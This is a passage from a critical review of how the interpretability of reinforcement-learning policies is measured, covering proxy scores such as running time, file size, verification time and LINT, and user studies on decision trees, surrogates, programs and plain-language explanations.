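Kohler and colleagues then compared the return of the best-performing policy of each kind with its readability scores. On either score, a neural network offered the best combination of return and readability in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the simple policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. Across tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of both readability scores.

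The proxies estimate how hard a program is for a person to read from the demands it places on a computer, which is only partly reasonable. Python takes about as long to multiply 22.592 by −0.03 as to check whether one number exceeds another, but most people find the comparison far easier. Replacing the label "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program easier to read but also makes the file larger, so a score based on file size would rate it as less readable.

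### The claimed agreement with user studies

Kohler and colleagues did not test their proxies on people. They argue that the proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of existing user studies. They cite Freitas and colleagues (2010), Martens and colleagues (2011) and Verbeke and colleagues (2011) for the claim that trees are easier to understand than models built on equations, and Lavrač (1999) for the claim that how interpretable people find a model depends on its size.

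All four works concern classifiers, which make one prediction at a time, and none appears to be an experiment on how well people read models. Lavrač's article is titled *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*. Judging by the title, Freitas and colleagues argue that comprehensible models are important for predicting protein function. Martens and colleagues discuss how to judge classifiers "from a user perspective", which is different from testing users, and Verbeke and colleagues build models to predict which customers will leave a company. These works may well reflect what specialists believe about trees and equations, but that is weaker support than the phrase "user studies" suggests.

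The comparison is also partly circular. Kohler and colleagues reject the folded measurements because these would contradict the supposed findings about people, then count the unfolded measurements' agreement with those findings as validation. They take the running times, which favour trees, as agreeing with the user studies, and the file sizes, which favour networks, as agreeing with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. Almost any ranking of trees and networks would therefore have matched either the studies or Lipton's argument.

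In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked inexperienced users to answer questions using different kinds of classifier. Users were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the outcome of each, than with trees or rules. A table and a tree can express exactly the same decisions, so layout alone can change how well people do. Kohler and colleagues do not cite this experiment, and their two proxies would not reliably detect such a difference because neither measures how a policy is laid out.

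Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing running time in a later experiment, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They counted the operations a computer performs to get a model's output for one input. In their example tree, reaching a leaf at depth five takes 17 operations, and reaching one at depth ten takes 32. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three hidden units. Participants then had to say what each model would output if one input changed slightly. The data were artificial and the inputs had names like "a" and "b", so knowledge of a field could not help.

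The table covers the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full attempt. Guessing would give 50% on either task.

| Model | Correct output | Correct after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

This is evidence for the order that running time produces. People also took longer when a model needed more operations. But accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only among the trees. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend among the logistic regressions or the neural networks, and because the two kinds of model had no operation counts in common, the experiment cannot separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. The participants were also reading classifiers rather than controllers. Even with the easiest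 kind, almost a quarter of them got the output wrong.

### Verification time

Another proposed proxy is how long software takes to prove something about a policy. For Lunar Lander, the software might check whether there is any state in which the craft is close to the ground and the policy pushes it downwards. It either finds such a state or proves there is none. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring interpretability by the computation such checks need. Bastani and colleagues had already compared trees and networks on verification time.

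Kohler and colleagues tested whether verification time agrees with their two proxies for interpretability. They generated 500 random queries per task and timed the ones that ended in a proof. Verification time rose exponentially as the policies became less interpretable by those proxies. They call this result another good validation of the method.

Verification time is a weak measure of readability. The timings cover only neural networks, because verifying trees requires different software and the times would not be comparable. Larger networks take longer to run, take up more bytes and take longer to verify, so all three numbers partly measure size. No one read the policies as part of the evaluation. Verification can help auditors by giving them a definite answer to a safety question without their having to read the policy, so it reveals little about whether they could have read it.

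### Asking a language model to rebuild the program

Bashir and colleagues' 2023 score, called LINT, measures something closer to comprehension. It applies to policies written as short programs:

1. One language model receives the program and describes in plain language what it does.
2. Another checks that the description contains no programming jargon. If it does, the first model has to try again.
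3. A third receives only the description and writes a new program from it.
4. The researcher runs both programs and measures how similarly they behave, for instance by the share of states in which they choose the same action.

Without the check, a description could repeat the program line by line, or even list the weights of a neural network. The idea is that a readable program can be translated into ordinary language and then reconstructed from that translation.

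The 2023 paper tested LINT without people by deliberately making programs harder to read. Bashir and colleagues took 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies, and padded them with lines that did not change their behaviour. The programs rebuilt from the descriptions agreed with the originals on 94.5% of actions with no padding, 86.6% with some and 73.2% with more. A different policy picked at random from the same set agreed on 73.3%, so by this measure the descriptions preserved nothing useful at the heaviest padding.

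In 2024 they tested the score on people. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, recruited 93 participants through the mailing lists of two computing science departments. Sixty read MicroRTS policies and 33 read policies for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. The participants rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5, then chose which of several videos showed the behaviour it would produce. The results for Karel were:

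| Program | Lines | LINT | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Maze | 7 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 12 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% |
| Seeder | 12 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% |
| TopOff | 14 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% |

LINT separates the two easiest programs from the other three but does not help rank those three, since it gives a slightly better score to TopOff, the program people understood worst. Its correlation with individual ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with correct video choices was only 0.20 and 0.13, so LINT accounts for about 4% and 2% of the variation in whether a person answered correctly. Those percentages are low partly because single right-or-wrong answers are noisy. Some participants also reported that they could easily rule out wrong videos for Seeder, which may have inflated Seeder's result.

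Asking the language model directly to rate the programs did worse. Its ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings for Karel programs (0.02) and a slight negative correlation for MicroRTS programs (−0.16).

Bashir and colleagues also conclude that simple counts, such as the number of lines, cannot capture interpretability, but their own data partly support line counts. In the Karel table, people always made fewer correct video choices for longer programs, apart from the two programs tied at 12 lines. In MicroRTS, people also did better on both 11-line programs than on either of the padded 23-line versions. The evidence against line counts comes from six C programs. Three of them won a contest for unreadable code and are shorter than their readable counterparts. Nobody in the study rated these six programs, so Bashir and colleagues assumed scores of 0 for the contest entries and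 1 for the others. The contest entries show that line counts fail when programmers compress code on purpose, but nine programs are too few to decide which score works better on ordinary policies.

LINT also depends on which language model calculates it. Both papers used GPT-4, and a more capable model would probably rebuild more programs, which would raise the programs' scores without making them easier for people to understand. Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may know more than the intended readers. Their participants came from computing departments, so the results may not apply to clinicians or passengers.

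### A mental-effort score that needs people

*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, describes a "mental effort metric" for *behaviour trees*. These trees break a task into steps and fallback plans. A sequence node runs its steps in order, and a selector node tries a second plan if the first fails. Wan and colleagues learn the trees from a network's recorded behaviour and prune them to make them easier to understand.

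The metric requires participants, so it isn't a proxy, despite its name. Wan and colleagues had ten people read explanations produced by four methods, answer multiple-choice questions and fill in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. They then divided the percentage of correct answers by the effort score. Their own method scored 85 ÷ 40 = 2.13, and ordinary decision trees scored 70 ÷ 50 = 1.40.

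The study reports only averages, not the spread of the answers or the participants' backgrounds, so readers cannot judge whether the 15-point difference in correct answers is more than chance or to whom it would apply. The ratio can also mislead. An explanation that led to 45% correct answers with an effort score of 20 would get a ratio of 2.25, higher than both methods, even though its readers would answer most questions incorrectly.

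The pruning step uses the tree's depth and number of nodes as a proxy for readability, and Wan and colleagues did not separately test whether reducing these helped anyone. They write that pruning preserves contingency plans, but also that plan B branches have a higher priority for deletion than plan A branches. If the algorithm follows the second rule, it first removes the plan B branches, which an auditor would most want to see.

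### From a score to a reader's performance

None of the proxies measures how accurately people read a policy. A policy may run in two microseconds and take up 900 bytes, but using those numbers to predict readers' accuracy would require data from people like the intended readers doing the same kind of task.

Existing data suggest that the conversion would not be simple. According to Slack and colleagues, Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, with 900 participants in total, on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. People took longer to use more complex sets, but the experiments found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. In other work, Lage and colleagues used people's responses to choose among decision trees. The most suitable proxy was the number of nodes for some datasets and the average path length for others.

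Proxies are more reliable when they rank versions of one type of model. If two trees use the same inputs and have similar fidelity, the one with shorter paths will probably be quicker to follow and, on Slack and colleagues' evidence, easier to follow correctly. A developer can reasonably use path length to decide which tree to show people. Comparisons between a tree and a neural network are less reliable, because the result can change with the proxy. A hospital could not use any of these scores to predict how many of its nurses would read a dosing tree correctly. None of the papers that propose the scores checks its score against the answers of nurses, or of any other group identified as experts in the controller's field.

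## Experiments in which people work out a policy's actions from a readable model

Instead of relying on a proxy, researchers can give people a readable model and a state and ask them which action follows. They have done this with controllers since at least 2020. The experiments don't all test the same thing, because the readable model was sometimes the controller, sometimes a surrogate for it, and in one case a description of single neurons inside a network. They also differ in what counts as a correct answer.

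### Fifteen people and a balancing pole

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) trains trees by reinforcement learning instead of distilling them from a network. Training starts with a soft tree, in which every question combines all the inputs, each with its own weight. After training, the researchers harden the tree, so that each question keeps only the input with the largest weight and each leaf keeps only its most probable action. They do the same with a *decision list*, a kind of tree in which one answer to each question leads to an action and the other leads to the next question.

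Silva and colleagues gave fifteen people an online questionnaire about Cart-Pole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each participant received a hardened tree, a hardened decision list and a neural network. For each model, participants worked out the action in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed them.

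Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network. The reported test statistic implies that the type of model accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside differences between people. Participants also finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network. The test statistic for the times was 26; it would have been 30 if the order of the three models from fastest to slowest had been the same for all 15 people. The list may have been the fastest and the tree the highest rated, but Silva and colleagues report no direct test between them.

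The 2020 paper also doesn't report how many of its 15 participants' 225 answers were right. It gives only their ratings and times, and guessing would have been faster than tracing the tree. Errors are a real possibility, because almost a quarter of the answers that Slack and colleagues collected about trees were wrong. The 2020 experiment therefore shows that people like trees and get through them quickly, but not whether they read them correctly.

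A person can trace a tree correctly and still understand the policy poorly. In the full Cart-Pole tree, two questions are irrelevant because either answer leads to the same action. Someone could answer both questions correctly for every state without noticing this.

The questionnaire used a simplified version of the network that had learned to balance the pole. Silva and colleagues limited each weight in this version to one of two values to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. They don't report how well the simplified network balances a pole, and participants who worked out its action correctly would learn nothing definite about the original network. After the questionnaire, participants saw the original and consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that network instead.

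Part of the difficulty probably came from the way the network was drawn. The real network had no hidden layer and no activation functions, so all it does is add up weighted inputs. With two possible actions, any network of this kind reduces to a single rule, because the difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum. The controller pushes right if

w₁ × position + w₂ × speed + w₃ × angle + w₄ × angular speed + b > 0,

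and pushes left otherwise. A reader needs four multiplications and four additions. That is still slower than a short tree, but it is a much more reasonable request than the diagram that participants said would have made them give up. The experiment compared a tree in its most readable form with a network in a less readable one.

If engineers deploy the hardened tree, people are reading the controller itself, so a correct answer about the tree is also a correct prediction of the controller's action. If they keep the soft tree, the hardened one is a surrogate, and its action may differ from the controller's. In Cart-Pole, hardening barely changed the tree's score, from 500 to 499.5, but lowered the list's from 500 to 414. In Lunar Lander, it lowered the tree's average score from 98 to −88.

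Silva and colleagues also fitted an ordinary decision tree to the recorded actions of the best Cart-Pole model, which is the usual way to make a surrogate. This tree scored 66, and the study's participants did not read it.

### A driving tree that is also the controller

Silva and Gombolay also co-wrote a later paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It keeps the tree in its readable form during training, because hardening the tree afterwards can change how it behaves.

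Their controllers choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, so each leaf contains a short formula in place of a fixed action. Suppose a reader follows a tree to a leaf with the formula

acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 2,

where the gap to the car ahead is in metres (the numbers are invented). At a gap of 30 metres, the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. The reader first answers the tree's questions and then does a small calculation. Paleja and colleagues can limit how many inputs each formula uses, and in their Lunar Lander example each formula uses only one. If a formula used every input, this last step would be as laborious as working through a linear policy.

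The controller adds random variation to its actions during training, but in use it outputs exactly what the formula gives. A person who follows the tree and does the arithmetic correctly will therefore predict the controller's action.

Paleja and colleagues ran a user study in which 34 people worked with driving policies presented as a tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network, both with and without context. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and ratings. Participants rated the trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than the neural networks.

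This agrees with the ratings from 2020, in a more realistic task and with about twice as many people. But it is still a finding about opinions, and people can find a model easy to simulate and simulate it wrongly, so accuracy matters more here than the ratings do. The trees also have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks they compete with, and Lipton's argument about deep trees and compact networks suggests that people might prefer a small model of either kind. Only a comparison between models of similar size could show whether people prefer the trees because they are trees or because they are small.

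Testing with and without context is useful because it can separate the ability to follow a model from knowledge of driving. Context could raise or lower accuracy. If a number is labelled as the distance to the car ahead, a reader is less likely to confuse it with another input. But a reader who knows that the car is close to a lorry may expect it to brake, and may answer "brake" even if the tree leads to "speed up". This expectation is partly useful to an auditor, because people find faults by noticing that the tree's answer is surprising. It lowers the score only if the auditor writes down the expected action instead of the tree's.

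Because the tree is the controller, the study can't show whether people learn anything true about a network from a surrogate. Its results on how people read trees should carry over to surrogates of similar size and layout, but someone would still have to measure how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the network.

### Scoring answers against the surrogate

Two more recent experiments do use surrogates. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for controllers with two actions. The extended version handles more actions, and builds its tree in four steps:

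1. Calculate SHAP values for the recorded states, as in ReShap.
2. Sort the states into as many groups as there are actions, putting states with similar SHAP values together.
3. For each pair of groups, find the state closest to the border between them.
4. Look up the network's action in each of these border states, and fit a tree to the results.

*Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions, which form 36 pairs. The tree is therefore built from 36 labelled states, although the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of play. These states were chosen to be borderline, so they give little information about what the network does in ordinary ones.

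Thirty people with prior training in reinforcement learning took part. They saw states from *Ms. Pac-Man* and the tree, and worked out an action in each of four trials. Qian and Zhao recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, regardless of what the network would have done in the same state, so the experiment measured how accurately people read the tree. Qian and Zhao are not entirely clear about the distinction between the tree and the network. They describe the task once as inferring the action chosen by the tree and elsewhere as inferring what "the agent" would do, and they say that it evaluates how well people can predict the agent's actions.

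In the game *Road Runner*, one of their trees agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states. A person who read that tree perfectly would score 100% under their rule while predicting little more than half of the network's actions. Participants read a different tree, but the rule would not have revealed a mismatch in either tree. Comparing returns would also have missed the mismatch in *Road Runner*, because the tree earned more points than its network.

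The researchers could easily score the same answers a second time against the trained network, since they have the network and can look up its action in each test state. The difference between the two scores would show how much accuracy readers lose because of the surrogate's errors.

Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the controller, but their study can't show an improvement because everyone read the same tree and there was nothing to compare it with. A high score would show that people trained in reinforcement learning can follow a short tree, as most people would expect.

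The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Qian and Zhao call this part of the study "trust calibration", which normally means that people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. They describe showing participants paired clips of the original controller and the surrogate, but they define the measure as a single rating of the tree after the four trials. By then, participants have practiced tracing the tree but still have little idea how often it agrees with the network or how well it plays.

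Qian and colleagues kept most of this design for their ReShap study, which had 50 participants. It used the same game, four trials, the same trust scale and the same scoring rule. The main change was that they fitted the tree to all the recorded states instead of a few borderline ones. This improved the surrogate, but the user study could not measure the improvement, because two trees that are equally easy to follow would get the same accuracy score even if one agreed with the network everywhere and the other in only half of all states.

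Each of the 50 participants completed only four trials, for up to 200 answers in total. If everyone saw the same four states, recruiting more people would make the average for those states more precise but would not show how hard the other states are. A tree of depth three can have eight leaves, and four trials reach at most four of them. Guessing could also succeed more often than the game's nine actions imply. The logistic regression fitted to the same network gives a score to only four actions, which suggests that the network never used the other five. A participant who chose at random among the actions printed on the leaves would then be right about 25% of the time.

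It is also unclear which tree supplied the correct answers. Qian and colleagues print a shortened tree but calculate fidelity and return for the full one. If participants saw the shortened tree and the answer key came from the full one, some correct readings of the shortened tree could have been marked wrong.

### Programs that describe single neurons

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fit a separate decision tree to each of a few neurons in a network, to predict how strongly that neuron responds in a given state. A path through a tree is a short list of conditions, which they call a *logic program*. For a driving network, a program might be "the car is right of the lane centre, and it is pointing left".

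Examining individual neurons can reveal things that a tree of actions would not. In a simulated running robot, one neuron's response rose and fell with the stages of each stride, while another was most active when the robot was about to trip. An operator could monitor the second neuron as a warning signal.

Wang and colleagues' human study had 62 questions per condition on programs extracted from driving networks, enough to detect only large differences. If about 70% of answers were correct, two conditions would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if the same people answered many of the questions.

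A logic program also leaves out the action. It is useful for learning what a neuron responds to. But a person can understand "right of the lane centre and pointing left" perfectly and still not know which way the network will steer, because that depends on how all its neurons combine.

The programs can also be wrong about the car. The method infers each program from the neuron's response, because the driving network receives camera images and the car's exact position may not be available on the road. Wang and colleagues checked how often the conditions in the inferred program were true of the car at that moment. Across six types of driving network, the conditions were true 52% to 62% of the time on average, so even someone who understood every program perfectly would be misinformed by at least a third of the conditions.

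Most of the paper's evidence for interpretability comes from proxies. Wang and colleagues introduce scores for how cleanly a network divides its work among neurons, and check them against the number and length of the programs. They justify this by citing Lage and colleagues, who found that larger explanations were linked to slower reading and lower satisfaction but not to accuracy, so program size indicates reading effort at best. For driving, the check is weak because the best score had rank correlations of only 0.66 to 0.77 with the size measures, and with six networks a correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

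### Which accuracy each experiment can measure

The table sets out what a correct reading amounts to in each experiment, whether or not the researchers report how many people managed it.

| Study | What people read | What a correct reading gives |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, tree and list | Hardened versions of trained policies | The controller's action, if the hardened version drives |
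| Silva and colleagues, network | Simplified stand-in | The stand-in's action only |
| Paleja and colleagues, tree | The controller itself | The controller's action |
| Wang and colleagues | Programs for single neurons | What a neuron responds to |
| Qian and Zhao | Surrogate tree | The surrogate's action only |
| Qian and colleagues | Surrogate tree | The surrogate's action only |

The strongest evidence for readable models therefore comes from studies in which the tree was itself the controller. When people read a surrogate for a whole policy, the researchers never compared their answers with the network's actions. The claim about surrogates requires evidence that people can follow a tree, but that evidence doesn't show whether their answers match what the network does.

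### Inputs without names

Another weakness of the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiments is that a participant could answer every question without knowing what the game is. The trees test only the 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In Qian and Zhao's worked example, the reader checks whether feature 12 (8,493.874) is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 (about 531) is at most 2,304.729, and finally whether feature 2 (5,753.206) is at most 6,694.608. All three conditions hold, so the answer is action 7.

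To follow this, the reader makes three comparisons between numbers, and learns as little about the game as from the ReShap trees. A player would even have to look up what "action 7" means.

Removing meaning from a test can be justified. Slack and colleagues gave their inputs meaningless names, so their results reflected only how hard each model was to follow. The same reasoning would justify using the *Ms. Pac-Man* questions to test tracing, but not using them as evidence that people understand the controller, because understanding involves the knowledge that such a test removes.

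An expert player could look at a screenshot and judge whether action 7 was a good move, but would need only the action for that, not this tree. To find a fault in the tree itself, such as a threshold that is too high or something important that the controller ignores, the player would have to know what the features stand for. An engineer might try to work out what feature 12 stands for by collecting all the screens where its value is high and looking for something they have in common. That is a research project for someone with machine-learning training, and the feature may well mix several things at once.

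Silva and colleagues' work on wildfires shows how much meaningful input names can help. They trained a tree to steer drones that track two spreading fires, with inputs such as the distance north to each fire. The best tree never moves a drone south or east, which works well in the simulator because the fires there always spread from the southeast to the northwest. A firefighter who read the tree would probably ask what happens when the wind changes, and would thereby find a serious limitation without knowing any machine learning. Silva and colleagues didn't test this with people, since their questionnaire covered only Cart-Pole.

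Qian and Zhao acknowledge that their features lack clear meanings, and plan to use models that link images to language to find better ones. A simpler option would have been to test people on Lunar Lander, for which they also built ReShap surrogates. The inputs there are physical quantities such as speed and angle, and they point out that people can read these surrogates directly. They limited the human study to *Ms. Pac-Man* to keep it simple, and picked the decision tree over the other surrogates because it performed well and gave the clearest if–then rules. But performance is a poor reason to choose a model for a study of comprehension, and the if–then format doesn't make rules understandable when the features in them lack clear meanings.

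However, meaningful inputs can make a surrogate less faithful to the network. Wang and colleagues write their driving programs in terms of the car's position in the lane and its heading, which any driver can understand. They chose those quantities themselves, and the network may be responding to something else in the image, such as a shadow or the edge of the road. They accept that quantities fixed in advance may fail to capture what a network has learned. The 16 unnamed features are closer to what the network uses but mean nothing to a reader. For controllers that work from images, a surrogate's makers may have to give up some faithfulness to get a tree that an expert can criticise.

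### What a readable model should have to beat

Silva and colleagues found trees better than a printed network, and so did the participants in Paleja and colleagues' study. But a printed network is a weak baseline, because nobody riding in a self-driving car would work out its next move by multiplying network weights on paper.

People usually learn what a machine does by watching it. A passenger who has spent an hour in a self-driving car has some idea of when it changes lanes, and a plant operator has seen a controller respond to hundreds of disturbances. People can also guess from general knowledge. In Cart-Pole, someone who had never seen the tree might guess that the controller pushes towards the side where the pole is leaning, and might be right much of the time. A tree is useful to that person only if it helps them predict the controller's actions better than this guess does.

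Anderson, Dodge and colleagues used a harder comparison of this kind in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They had 124 people who were not AI experts watch a controller play a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. A second also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect the controller's choice. A third saw the game with *reward bars*, which show how much of each type of reward the controller expects from each action, and a fourth saw both additions. The researchers then scored how well participants described how the controller worked.

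Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that had just watched. This doesn't prove that either explanation is useless alone, because four equal groups would have had 31 people each, and an experiment of that size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations. Both explanations look helpful at first sight, and either would presumably have done much better in an easier comparison, such as against a page of network weights.

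Anderson and colleagues didn't test decision trees, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a tree would have helped people more than watching the controller. Their test was also harder than tracing a path through a tree, because participants had to describe what the controller was doing in general, with no printed rule to follow. People might do well on such a test with a tree, since it shows the whole policy at once, while saliency maps and reward bars explain one decision at a time. They might also do badly if they trace paths without understanding the policy as a whole.

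Comparing a tree with another kind of explanation is also a harder test than comparing it with a printed network. If a paragraph with the same rules works as well as a tree, the benefit comes from the rules and not from the diagram. Paleja and colleagues' paragraph condition allows this comparison, and later experiments with text and programs extend it. The fairest version would also give each group the same amount of time. Otherwise, people who study a tree for ten minutes could do better than people who watch the policy for one minute simply because they had longer.

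People who read a surrogate learn its mistakes, which they would avoid by watching the network's real actions. These experiments could not reveal this advantage of watching. If a surrogate tree is wrong whenever another car cuts in, someone who has seen the network brake in that situation a few times will predict its actions better than someone who trusts the tree. A comparison of reading with watching should therefore report separate results for the states where the surrogate and the network disagree.

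## Experiments comparing trees, programs and plain language

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether the format of a set of rules matters, a question left open by Paleja and colleagues' paragraph condition. They report the results in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. In their highway study, mentioned earlier, 231 people each used one of four formats to predict what a self-driving car would do, then rated that format.

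### One driving policy in four formats

The policy came from a collection of 200 that people had written for the simulated car in earlier work. It is a complete tree of depth three, which means seven questions and eight leaves. The study involved no neural network, so the tree was the controller and not a surrogate. Tambwekar and Gombolay turned it into four explanations:

- *Tree*: the diagram itself.
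- *Basic text*: a paragraph that a simple template generated from the tree.
- *Simplified text*: the same content in easier words, with indentation.
- *Program*: if–else statements in pseudo-code.

Participants, whom the researchers recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, each saw one format. Forty-six reported some computer-science experience, which leaves 185, or 80%, without it. The session took about 18 minutes and had four steps:

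1. Watch a one-minute video of the car that ends either at a finish line or in a crash. The same policy drives in both versions.
2. Watch four eight-second clips. After each, choose what the car will do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rate your confidence.
3. Answer the same four questions again, this time with the explanation.
4. Rate the explanation.

Participants could replay the first video whenever they liked, so an explanation had to add something beyond what they could learn from watching the car. But no group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement between the two rounds may have come from practice. We can therefore use the study to rank the formats, but not to measure how much any of them helped.

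To get the right answer, participants had to follow the explanation correctly, judge from a moving picture whether each condition in the rules held, and then work out several actions in a row.

### The confidence-weighted score

The main measure combines correctness with confidence:

score = Σ (c_after × δ_after) − Σ (c_before × δ_before).

Each sum runs over the four questions. δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". The score can range from −8 to 8.

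Suppose someone first gets two questions right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6, for a total of zero. With the explanation, the same person gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The score is then 2 − 0 = 2.

Counting confidence makes sense for a safety-critical machine, because a passenger who is sure of a wrong prediction is in more danger than one who is unsure. But the score can also rise without anyone learning anything about the car. Someone who gets three of the four questions right in both rounds gains 1.2 points if their confidence rises from 0.4 to 1 on all four. Someone who gets every question wrong in both rounds gains 3.2 points if they go from extremely confident to not confident at all. The number of correct answers in the second round, which Tambwekar and Gombolay also report, is easier to interpret.

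### People predicted better with trees but preferred simplified text

The table gives the significant differences in prediction.

| Measure | Comparison | Estimated advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of four | Tree over simplified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Correct answers out of four | Tree over basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Weighted score | Tree over simplified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
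| Weighted score | Program over simplified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |

An advantage of more than one correct answer in four is large. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. (The estimates are 29.1 and 47.6, but they are on a transformed scale, so they give the direction of the difference and not a number of rating points.)

Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a conflict between the formats people prefer and the formats that help them. The conflict is real but narrower than they suggest. They report that people found text more usable than trees, but this comparison rests on usefulness ratings of the simplified text. Participants rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and they report no significant difference in ease of use between tree and text.

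The format had no significant effect on trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay suspect that watching a simulation did not make the consequences of a crash feel real. People whose first video ended in a crash rated the explained system as less pleasant and less of a good idea, but the ending did not affect their prediction scores. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners had no significant effect on any measure.

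All four formats describe the controller exactly and contain the same seven questions and eight outcomes, so neither fidelity nor model size can explain these differences. A likely reason for the tree's advantage is that a reader can ignore half the diagram after the first answer, whereas a reader of a paragraph has to search for the sentence that applies.

Tambwekar and Gombolay wrote the simplified text to make the rules easier to understand, but it trailed the tree by about as much as the basic text did. Simplifying the wording seems to have improved only the explanation's perceived usefulness.

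### Do trees help people without computing experience?

The average result may not apply to most participants. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little computer-science experience had "significantly improved relative prediction scores" with simplified text, compared with the tree (estimate −2.16, standard error 0.61) or the program (−1.44, standard error 0.61). "Relative" here means that the text's disadvantage was smaller among these people, not that they did better with text than with a tree.

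How much smaller is unclear, because the paper doesn't give separate results for people with and without experience. The answer depends on whom the headline advantage of 2.52 points describes:

- If it is an average over all participants, the tree's advantage over simplified text was about 2.1 points for inexperienced people and 4.2 for experienced ones. Trees would then be clearly better for both.
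- If it describes only the experienced participants, the advantage for inexperienced people was 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points. The program's advantage for them was 1.41 − 1.44, or practically zero.

The second possibility matches how regression software normally reports results. When a model lets the effect of format vary with experience, the main estimate for format applies to whichever experience group the software uses as the reference.

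The standard errors also suggest that the comparison covers only the experienced participants. With equal numbers in each format, about 58 people saw the tree and 58 saw the simplified text. A standard error of 0.37 in the number of correct answers would then require a standard deviation of about 2, the largest possible for a count from zero to four, which would occur only if half the participants got every question right and the other half got every question wrong. With only the experienced participants, 11 or 12 per format, the standard deviation would be an unremarkable 0.9. For the weighted score, it would be 3.0 with the full groups and 1.3 with the small ones.

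So the tree probably gave the inexperienced majority an advantage of about 0.4 points on a 16-point range, with a margin of error that includes zero. Across all participants, the advantage would be about 0.8 points, nearly two-thirds of it due to the fifth who had computing experience. These estimates are inferred from the published figures, and other terms in the regression could also have inflated the standard errors. Separate averages for the two groups would settle the matter, but the study's data are confidential.

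If trees help everyone, a company that lets passengers pick their favourite format will leave many of them worse at predicting what the car will do. Most passengers would lose little accuracy with simplified text, which they like more, if trees mainly help people who can program. Tambwekar and Gombolay recommend fitting the format to the person. They cite a 2024 experiment on personalised explanations in which people wrongly followed the AI less often when the explanations balanced preference against performance than when they were based on preference alone.

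One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Another found the text unhelpful and went back to guessing from the video. But a third said the tree had drawn attention to the other car that mattered most in the decision.

### Having a language model describe the tree

Both texts in the highway study were exact because they were written from a small tree, either with a template or by hand. For a large tree, an exact text would be impractically long. Zhang, Guo and colleagues proposed having a language model write a short explanation instead in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023). They developed the system further in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025).

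The system works in three stages:

1. Distil the controller into a decision tree. The two later papers use DAgger for this.
2. For the state in question, take the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, which is a list of conditions that all hold.
3. Turn the list into plain sentences and give it to a language model, together with a description of the task and three sample explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes an explanation of the action.

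The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer removes rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. The pair may follow one of three strategies: deal with rubble and victims as they find them, explore every room first, or ignore everything and move in a fixed pattern.

One sample path has 32 conditions, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)" and "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The expert explains the path in two sentences, saying that the engineer is moving east because there is rubble in room (2, 2) and that it seems to be looking for rubble to remove.

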